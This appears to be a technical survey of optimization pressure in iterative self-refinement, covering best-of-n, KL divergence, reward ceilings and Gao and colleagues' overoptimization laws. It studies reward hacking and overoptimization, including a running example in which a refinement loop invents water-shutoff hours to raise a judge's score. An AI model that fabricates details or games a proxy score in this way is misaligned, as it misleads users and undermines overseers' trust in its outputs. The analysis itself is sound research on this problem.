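# How much optimization pressure iterative self-refinement puts on a reward signal

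## Refinement loops, reward signals and what optimization pressure means

Iterative self-refinement is a way of improving a language model's answer without retraining the model. The model writes a draft, criticises it, and rewrites it using the criticism, for as many rounds as the user wants. Suppose a landlord asks for a short notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday. The first draft gives little more than the day. The same model, now prompted to act as a critic, rates the draft 5 out of 10 and complains that it gives no hours. The second draft says the water will be off from nine until noon. The critic rates this draft 7 and complains that the tone is curt, so the third draft adds an apology and thanks everyone for their patience. The critic rates it 9, even though the landlord never mentioned any hours and the model made them up.

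With the same effort, the landlord could have asked for three separate drafts, had the critic rate each one, and kept the best. This is best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of drafts. The optimization pressure it puts on the rating is fairly easy to reason about, because the critic only chooses among drafts the model would have written anyway. In a refinement loop, each rewrite starts from a new prompt that contains an old draft and usually a criticism of it. Two rounds of refinement might put much more pressure on the rating than choosing among three drafts does, or almost none.

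The answer matters because ratings are imperfect and refinement loops are now common. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on an abstract reasoning contest, calls the refinement loop the defining theme of 2025. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's ratings of its own edited essays diverged from those of human readers.

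### Self-Refine

The standard form of the method comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. Models had criticised text before that: *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model checks outputs against written principles. Self-Refine needs one model $M$ and three prompts, for drafting, for feedback and for rewriting. With $x$ for the request, $y_t$ for the draft after $t$ rewrites and $f_t$ for the critique of that draft, the loop is

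$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}}, x), \qquad f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}}, x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t).$$

The refinement loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the original experiments) or when the critique contains a signal to stop, then returns the last draft.

Across seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, Madaan and colleagues reported that self-refinement improved scores by an average of about 20 percentage points over a single attempt. The gains varied widely by task. GPT-4's score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which gave the rewriting step nothing to correct.

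### The parts of a loop

Later researchers have varied nearly every part of this recipe.

The critique can come from the writer itself, from another model, or from a program. The model that criticises or scores the drafts is the judge, and in self-refinement it is also the writer. This removes the need for a separate judge, but *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* points out that it is circular, because a judge with the writer's blind spots will miss the writer's mistakes. Madaan and colleagues examined failed cases in coding and mathematics and attributed 61% to feedback that proposed a bad fix, 33% to feedback that put the error in the wrong place, and only 6% to the writer applying good feedback incorrectly.

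Even a strong feedback signal does not guarantee that revision moves the text towards the target. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge with a program that listed every remaining violation of a checkable rule, such as an exact word count. Nineteen models got up to eight revisions each. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the runs that failed often reproduced an earlier draft exactly.

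The judge may also attach a score to the critique. This score has two very different uses. It can be included in the prompt as additional feedback, or a program outside the model can use it to decide which draft to keep.

Refinement loops also differ in what stays in the context, the text the model sees when it rewrites. Self-Refine keeps every earlier draft and critique. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared that with showing the model only its last solution, which worked slightly better on competition mathematics. When the models saw the full history, they reasoned at much less length and tended to return nearly the same solution.

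Finally, a loop needs a rule for what to return. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes the usual convention for software agents, which is to return any attempt that passes the test, or the last attempt if no test is available. The last attempt can be worse than an earlier one, because rewriting also introduces errors. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had the small model Llama-3.1-8B reconsider its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 25.5 points, as the model corrected 381 wrong answers but spoiled 44 right ones, or 19.1% of those it had originally got right.

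A loop can guard against this by rejecting drafts that score worse. *ReLook* (2025), a system for training models to write web pages, accepts a revision only if it beats the best score so far, and makes up to ten further attempts per round before giving up. It uses this rule because, according to the paper, revisions sometimes scored below the draft they replaced even when the suggestions were good. The rule ensures that each accepted draft scores higher than the last, but the draft may not be any better. In the landlord's case, it would have locked in the invented hours at the first rewrite, since 7 is higher than 5.

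### Four versions

For measuring optimization pressure, refinement loops differ mainly in what information the rewriting step receives and whether a score determines which draft is kept.

| Version | What the model sees when it rewrites | Role of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting without a critique | The request, one or more earlier drafts, and an instruction such as "Please re-answer" | None |
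| Critique only | The same, plus written criticism | None, though the criticism may reflect what the judge would score highly |
| Critique with score | The same, plus the judge's number | Informs the rewrite; the loop returns the last draft regardless |
| Selection among drafts by score | Any of the above | Decides which draft the loop keeps |

How much the critique adds is hard to predict. Madaan and colleagues removed the feedback step from their loop, so the model rewrote its output without a critique. The score on code optimization fell only slightly, from 27.5 to 24.8. On sentiment reversal, the task of rewriting a review so that its opinion flips, the score fell from 43.2 to zero. On competition mathematics, by contrast, Gu and colleagues found that a bare "Please re-answer" worked better than an instruction to look for problems and fix them.

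Comparisons with independent drafts are just as mixed. Human raters in the Self-Refine experiments preferred one refined answer to all four unrefined ones. Gu and colleagues tested reasoning models on mathematics and code, and got better results from independent drafts, combined by majority vote or best-of-n, than from the same number of successive rewrites. Independent drafts still did better when the same vote or selection was applied to the rewrites. Prompt length did not explain the difference, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompts did no visible harm. The rewrites resembled one another more than the independent drafts did, and the researchers think this lack of exploration is a main cause.

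External feedback can reverse the ranking and put refinement ahead of independent sampling. *ReAPO* (2026) tested a small model on competition mathematics, giving it a second try, conditioned on an answer checker's verdict, whenever the first failed. At large budgets, this matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses, though independent attempts were slightly ahead when only a handful were allowed. All these experiments count good answers per draft, which is what a user cares about, but none of them measures how much optimization pressure the loop put on the judge's score.

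### Proxy reward, gold reward and the base policy

We measure optimization pressure from the base policy, which is the distribution of answers that the unmodified model gives to a prompt in one attempt. The landlord's first draft is one sample from that distribution.

The proxy reward is the score that a procedure optimizes, such as a judge's rating, a test result, or the output of a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The gold reward is the independent measure of quality that the proxy stands in for, such as human ratings or hidden tests. Both terms come from work on reward models. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized against the smaller models,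 and checked the results with the large one.

Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the term more strictly, only for cases where the gold reward falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an overoptimized model has really improved, but on the wrong measure.

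An inaccurate measure does not always do damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. Every score is off, but the ranking of answers is right, so choosing by the proxy is as good as choosing by the gold reward. The damage comes when the error favours some answers over others and a procedure finds those answers.

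### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a procedure has moved a model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a new distribution of answers $\pi$ and the base policy $\pi_0$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Two outcomes are enough to see how it behaves. Say the base policy includes an apology in half of its notices, and after refinement 90% have one. Ignoring every other difference between the notices, the divergence is

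$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

If every refined notice apologised, it would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The value is larger for rarer behaviour. Going from one notice in a hundred to all of them gives $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats. The measure is only loosely a distance because it is asymmetric. Going from 90% to 50% gives 0.51 nats, while going from 50% to 90% gives 0.37. It is also infinite if the new distribution includes an answer that the base policy could never give. This rarely matters in practice because, as Wahi notes, a language model sampled without hard exclusions gives every possible text of finite length a nonzero probability.

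### Movement and pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure favours outputs that the proxy scores highly. People who work on reward models often treat KL divergence as if it were the same thing. Aouad and colleagues write that a cap on the divergence constrains optimization pressure. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual bound on best-of-n's divergence depends only on n, and concludes that all reward models are under the same pressure at a given n. Using divergence as shorthand for pressure is reasonable for best-of-n, because the procedure only selects for higher scores and so all of its divergence comes from the score.

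A refinement loop can also move its outputs far from the base policy without putting any pressure on the score. For example, a judge might always ask for the whole answer to be rewritten in French. If the base policy replies to an English request in French one time in a million, the loop's outputs end up at least $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or 13.8 nats, from the base policy. The largest best-of-n run by Gao and colleagues, which picked the best of 60,000 drafts, moved about 10 nats. Yet if the translations are faithful and the quality score treats both languages alike, the loop leaves the average score unchanged.

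This is unsurprising, because the formula doesn't include a score. Cutting the share of notices with an apology from 50% to 10% produces the same divergence, 0.37 nats, as raising it to 90%, but a judge who likes apologies will raise the score after the increase and lower it after the cut. Gao and colleagues warned that some changes to a model are orthogonal to the reward and increase divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across different methods.

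Self-refinement can change a model's answers even when no score guides the revision. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) showed five models their own earlier answers and let them revise, with no new information. On multiple-choice mathematics, the second pass was statistically indistinguishable from sampling again for four of the five models. When the task was to guess the star rating behind a film review, all five models' guesses moved away from the true ratings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's squared error grew by 29%. The researchers suspect that the models reverted towards their default guesses, but they do not rule out other explanations.

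Conversely, even a small shift can be dangerous because, as Wahi points out, a flaw in the scoring may lie close enough to what the model already does for that shift to exploit it. If one in ten of the base policy's notices invents the hours, and the judge gives higher scores to notices that include hours, a loop that raises that share to one in two has moved the policy only 0.51 nats.

A measure of pressure therefore has to include the score. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, does this by ranking the possible outcomes by preference and taking the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. The original version counts outcomes or uses some measure over them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. For a refinement loop, the natural default is the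 base policy. If one base-policy draft in eight scores at least as well as the loop's final answer, the loop gets 3 bits. The French loop typically gets about 1 bit, the same as a median first draft, since half of all first drafts score at least that well.

A loop can put net pressure on a reward signal only if it changes the distribution of answers from the base policy's, because identical answer distributions have identical score distributions. When the answer distributions differ, the divergence between them limits how much the scores can have shifted, but the actual shift may be anywhere from almost zero to that limit.

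## How far best-of-n and reinforcement learning move from the base model

For best-of-n, the divergence from the base model can be calculated from n alone, without knowing the judge or the task. Reinforcement learning, which retrains a model's weights to produce higher-scoring answers, has no such formula, but theory describes the policy it should reach. Theory also gives an upper limit on the reward that any procedure can gain at a given divergence. Unlike the best-of-n formula, that limit applies to refinement loops without modification.

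### The best-of-n formula

A draft's rank $u$ is the fraction of base-policy drafts that score no higher, so a median draft has rank 0.5. If scores vary continuously, so that two drafts never tie, the rank of a random base-policy draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Best-of-n keeps the highest-ranked of $n$ drafts. The winner ranks below $u$ only when all $n$ drafts do, which has probability $u^n$ because the drafts are independent. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative, $n u^{n-1}$, whereas a single draft has density 1 at every rank. So best-of-n is $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as the base policy to return a draft of rank $u$. For a landlord who keeps the best of three drafts, the factor is $3u^2$. A draft at the top of the ranking becomes three times as likely as before, a median draft three-quarters as likely, and a draft of rank 0.1 only 3% as likely.

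The procedure ignores everything about a draft except its score, so the divergence between the answers is the same as the divergence between the ranks:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du \;=\; \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Integration by parts gives $-1/n$ for the second integral. The landlord's three drafts come to 0.43 nats.

Best-of-n diverges from the base model by up to one nat less than $\ln n$, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives as a natural first guess. A policy that draws only from the top $1/n$ of drafts has a divergence of $\ln n$. Best-of-n diverges less because sometimes all n drafts fall below that top $1/n$, which happens about 37% of the time when n is large.

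The same ranks also give the win rate, which is how often the chosen draft outscores a fresh draft from the base policy. The fresh draft is as likely as each of the $n$ candidates to score highest, so it beats the chosen draft with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the chosen draft wins with probability $n/(n+1)$.

| Drafts (n) | Divergence (nats) | Win rate over one base-policy draft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
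| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Best-of-n's divergence from the base model grows slowly with n. Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion drafts. OpenAI therefore considered best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization. With reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization, its researchers typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

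### When the formula overstates the divergence

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that the formula for best-of-n's divergence from the base model is only an upper bound, though many papers on reward models treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n drafts are that answer. As n grows, the probability of returning the better answer rises from one half towards one, so the divergence approaches $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps rising with n.

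*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a proof that explains the gap and also covers ties. Sampling from the base policy is equivalent to drawing a random rank and looking up the answer at that position in the ordering. Best-of-n uses the same lookup on the largest of n random ranks. Passing two distributions through the same lookup cannot increase the divergence between them (the data processing inequality). If every rank leads to a different answer, the lookup loses no information and the formula is exact. If a range of ranks leads to one answer, or to a group of tied answers, the differences within that range are lost and the divergence is smaller.

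Ties are normal when a judge scores in whole numbers, as the landlord's critic did. If one draft in ten gets the top mark, best-of-n can make those drafts at most ten times as likely, so its divergence never exceeds $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. Best-of-64 already reaches 2.29 nats.

The formula can also be less accurate when answers are short. When every answer has a different score, Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the base policy's probability for its most likely answer. If $\delta$ is at most one in a million, the error at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats. A reply of several paragraphs easily meets that condition, but a short factual reply may not. With Google's Gemma 9B model and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula gave values well above the true divergence once n reached about 20.

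Another example has five possible answers, and the highest-scoring one has a probability of only one in 10,000. The divergence levels off early, once best-of-n consistently picks the best of the four common answers, and climbs again at around n = 10,000, when the samples start to include the rare one. If the rare answer scored highest because of a flaw in the judge, tests with a few hundred drafts would probably miss the flaw.

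The formula also depends on the selection rule. Suppose a program redraws until a draft passes a score threshold that one base-policy draft in 64 meets. It needs 64 draws on average, as many as best-of-64, but its output is a random draw from the top 1/64 of drafts. The divergence is therefore $\ln 64$, or 4.16 nats, almost 1 nat more than best-of-64. The win rate is also higher, at 99.2%, but best-of-n with the same divergence would have a higher one still. Beirami and colleagues concluded that redrawing gives a higher win rate than best-of-n for the same computation, but a lower one for the same divergence.

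### The exponentially reweighted policy

The policy with the highest average reward at a given divergence multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by the exponential of its reward $r(y)$:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the reweighting, and $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At $\lambda = 0$ the result is the base policy. Suppose half of the landlord's first drafts include an apology, and the judge gives those drafts one extra point but otherwise scores all drafts equally. With $\lambda = \ln 9$, about 2.2, each draft with an apology gets nine times its former weight, and the share of such drafts rises from 50% to 90%. This is the 0.37-nat shift from the earlier example. Two drafts with the same score keep the same relative odds, so the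 reweighting changes the odds only between drafts with different scores.

To see why no other policy does better, substitute the definition of $\pi_\lambda$ into the formula for KL divergence. For any policy $\pi$, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \ln Z_\lambda,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is the policy's average reward. The left side is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ is $\pi_\lambda$ itself. Any other policy with the same average reward must therefore be further from the base policy. The result is much older than language models, and $\pi_\lambda$ is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it and several related theorems from essentially this one line of algebra.

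Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for divergence from the base policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. By the same identity, this objective equals a constant minus $\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$, so maximizing it minimizes the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi_\lambda$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets $\pi_\lambda$ as the result of a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

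Trained models may miss this target. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common training algorithms optimize stand-ins for the penalized objective. Some recent methods drop the penalty. Without it, policies at very different distances from the base policy can earn the same pass/fail reward. Among policies that always pass, the closest to the base policy is the base policy restricted to passing answers. If one in ten of the base policy's answers passes, this restricted policy has a divergence of 2.3 nats from it. A model that always repeats a single correct answer, which the base policy gives one time in a million, earns the same reward with a divergence of 13.8 nats.

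*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) argues that a weak penalty for diverging from the base policy does not reliably prevent collapse onto a few correct answers. In an example with five answers, three of them correct, one candidate policy keeps the base policy's proportions among the correct answers but fails 7% of the time. Another fails only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. Their divergences from the base policy are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second policy has the higher objective once the penalty drops below about 0.06 points per nat. The ideal policy would beat both, but a real network may be unable to represent it, and Dymetman argues that training then tends to collapse.

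OpenAI found that best-of-n gained more reward per nat than reinforcement learning at small divergences from the base model, but needed far more computation to reach large divergences.

Best-of-n is close to optimal because it is an exponential reweighting. Its factor $n u^{n-1}$ equals $n\,e^{(n-1)\ln u}$, which is the optimal reweighting for a judge whose score is the logarithm of the rank $u$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) proved in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for a continuous score, best-of-n matches the optimal policy exactly only if the score is a linear function of $\ln u$. Such a score has a maximum with many drafts near it and a long tail of bad drafts.

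For other scores, the two policies match more closely as the text gets longer, under idealized conditions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that they converge when every token is independent of the others. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this to tokens that depend on the text just before them. Both proofs assume that the reward is a sum over parts of the text and that n grows exponentially with the text's length, so they are only a rough guide to best-of-64.

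Soft best-of-n approximates the reweighted policy without training. It draws several drafts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proved that soft best-of-n never moves further from the base policy than $\pi_\lambda$ does, however many drafts it uses.

### A ceiling on the reward gain

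The identity also limits what any policy can gain. Because its left side is never negative,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \ln Z_\lambda.$$

To turn this into a number, one needs to know how often the base policy produces extreme scores. Suppose the scores have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme scores become rare at least as fast as on some bell curve. Formally, with $\mu$ for the base policy's average score, there is a number $\sigma$ such that $\ln Z_\lambda \le \lambda\mu + \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $\lambda$. Substitute this, subtract $\lambda\mu$ and divide by $\lambda$:

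$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive $\lambda$, so it holds for the one that makes the right side smallest, which is $\lambda = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$. The two terms are then equal, and their sum is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

Mroueh identified this as the source of the square-root pattern that experimenters had found in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, where doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Mroueh also noted that the limit "can not be broken with a better algorithm".

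$\sigma$ is at least the standard deviation of the scores. The two are equal for a bell curve, but $\sigma$ can be larger for other distributions. A score with a fixed range always has such a $\sigma$, which is at most half the range. For a judge that marks from 1 to 10, $\sigma$ is therefore at most 4.5, but using 4.5 gives a loose ceiling if most drafts get a 6 or a 7. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) describes a version for bounded scores that also uses their actual variance. The relevant spread is among answers to the same prompt. Pooling scores from easy and hard prompts inflates $\sigma$ and makes the ceiling unnecessarily loose.

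The inequality bounds both decreases and increases in any measure of the answers, including the gold reward with its own $\sigma$. A small divergence therefore limits the damage as well as the gain, but the limit is loose. At half a nat, the gold reward could still fall by a whole $\sigma$, and experiments are needed to find out how far it falls in practice.

### Heavier tails

The limit on reward gain is higher when the distribution of scores has heavier tails. Mroueh shows that if the probability of extreme scores falls only about as fast as an exponential curve, the limit includes an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. At large divergences, the limit is then roughly proportional to the KL divergence instead of its square root.

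With still heavier tails, a fixed divergence no longer limits the average score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a score heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policy then achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy. Suppose that, for any large number $t$, one base-policy answer in $t^2$ scores above $t$. Answers that score above a million are then one in a trillion. Raising their frequency to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average score, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. Almost every answer stays the same, and the increase comes from a few extreme scores. If those scores are errors, true quality hardly changes.

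The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not appear to have heavy tails. When Starling 7B, a reward model, scored 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, the distribution of scores was roughly bell-shaped. The researchers also searched directly for strings of tokens with high scores, but these were so improbable that using the best one just 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the base model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are impossible when a judge scores on a fixed scale, but they are possible when the score has no upper limit, such as how many times faster a program runs.

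### Scores on a bell curve

When base-policy scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, everything has an exact value. Multiplying the curve by $e^{\lambda r}$ slides it upwards by $\lambda\sigma^2$ without changing its width. The divergence of the shifted curve is $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, so

$$\text{gain} = \lambda\sigma^2 = \sigma\sqrt{2 \cdot \tfrac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

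The reweighted policy meets the ceiling at every divergence, which proves that the ceiling cannot be lowered for scores of this kind.

For best-of-n, the gain is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it as $(0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$ standard deviations. For n = 64 this gives 2.34, while the maximum possible gain at 3.17 nats is 2.52. The gain and the maximum are 0.56 and 0.62 at n = 2, and 4.28 and 4.47 at n = 60,000, so best-of-n achieves between 90% and 96% of the possible gain over this range.

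The reweighted policy could match best-of-64's gain with 2.74 nats. Best-of-64's other 0.43 nats come from narrowing the spread of scores to less than half its original width, which makes the result more predictable but does not raise the average.

### Drafts that depend on one another

The ceiling holds whether the policy's answers come from sampling, training, a refinement loop or a human editor. The proof uses only the divergence of the final answers from the base policy and the spread of the base policy's scores. The ceiling also implies a minimum divergence for a given gain. If a loop raises a bell-shaped score by two standard deviations, its final answers must be at least 2 nats from the base policy.

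The best-of-n formula fails when the drafts influence one another. Suppose a writer always follows a draft of rank $r$ with one of rank $1 - r$, such as 0.3 and then 0.7. Each draft on its own is still an ordinary sample from the base policy. But the better of the two always falls in the top half, so the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, instead of the 0.19 that the formula gives for n = 2.

If each draft individually follows the base policy, choosing among n drafts can make no answer more than n times as likely, even if the drafts depend on one another. The divergence from the base policy is therefore at most $\ln n$. For normally distributed scores, this limits the expected maximum to $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ above the mean. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) states the same bound for both dependent and independent draws. For 64 drafts, the bound is 2.88 standard deviations.

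A refinement loop removes even this protection, because rewritten drafts are no longer samples from the base policy. With the judge who wants every answer in French, a single rewrite can move the answers 13.8 nats from the base policy without any selection. If each rewrite instead copies the previous draft, a loop can pick the best of 64 drafts without moving from the base policy at all.

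## How true quality changes as the proxy score is pushed up

The gold reward can fall as well as rise within the ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Researchers have to optimize a proxy and measure the gold reward along the way to find out which happens. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and later studies have largely copied their design.

### The experiment on GPT-3 models

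Gao and colleagues' gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. The base policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on answers that people had written.

The researchers generated 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller models because these barely beat chance at predicting the preferred answer.

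They then optimized against the proxies, using best-of-n with up to 60,000 drafts and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. To make the scores comparable, they set the base policy's average score to zero and the standard deviation of the gold scores to one.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Individual prompts can differ from this average. In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The top-scoring answer among 10 drafts was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 drafts, the winner was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 drafts, the winner was an answer about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher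 than the sponge's.

The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment is itself a reward model with its own errors, so the experiment measures only how badly the proxy imitates that model. They note that any gap between the gold reward and what people want would be a further source of overoptimization.

### The two fitted laws

The researchers found that simple formulas fit the average gold reward when they measured distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

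$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

In both curves, $\alpha$ controls the gain and $\beta$ controls the loss that eventually overtakes it. Their values depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope is zero when | $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ | $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d = 0$ |
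| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Whole gain is gone at | 4 times the peak's KL | about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 drafts, at 1.25 standard deviations above the base policy's average. At 60,000 drafts it is still 1.16 standard deviations above. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion drafts, so in practice only reinforcement learning could reduce the gold reward that much.

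Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying them on data, so the formulas should be judged by how well they predict new results. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to 1,000 drafts, or 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the run to 60,000 drafts, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right very close to the base policy, but a version without this flaw extrapolated worse. The proxy reward was harder to predict. It grew roughly in proportion to $d$, but a straight line did not fit well.

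Results improved smoothly as the proxy got larger. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ changed, shrinking as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

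### Regressional and extremal errors

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimize it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Gao and colleagues use two of them, regressional and extremal, to explain their two coefficients.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. In the simplest model, the proxy reward equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow bell curves, the share of any proxy gain that is real is

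$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise in the proxy varies as much as the gold reward, half of each point gained on the proxy is a gain in the gold reward. If both have a standard deviation of one, the exponentially reweighted policy raises the proxy by $2d$ and the gold reward by $d$. Optimizing the gold reward directly would raise it by $1.41d$ for the same $d$.

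This kind of noise lowers the slope of the gold reward but keeps the line straight, so the reward never turns down. Gao and colleagues therefore interpreted the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as the regressional part, and concluded that something else must make the gold reward fall.

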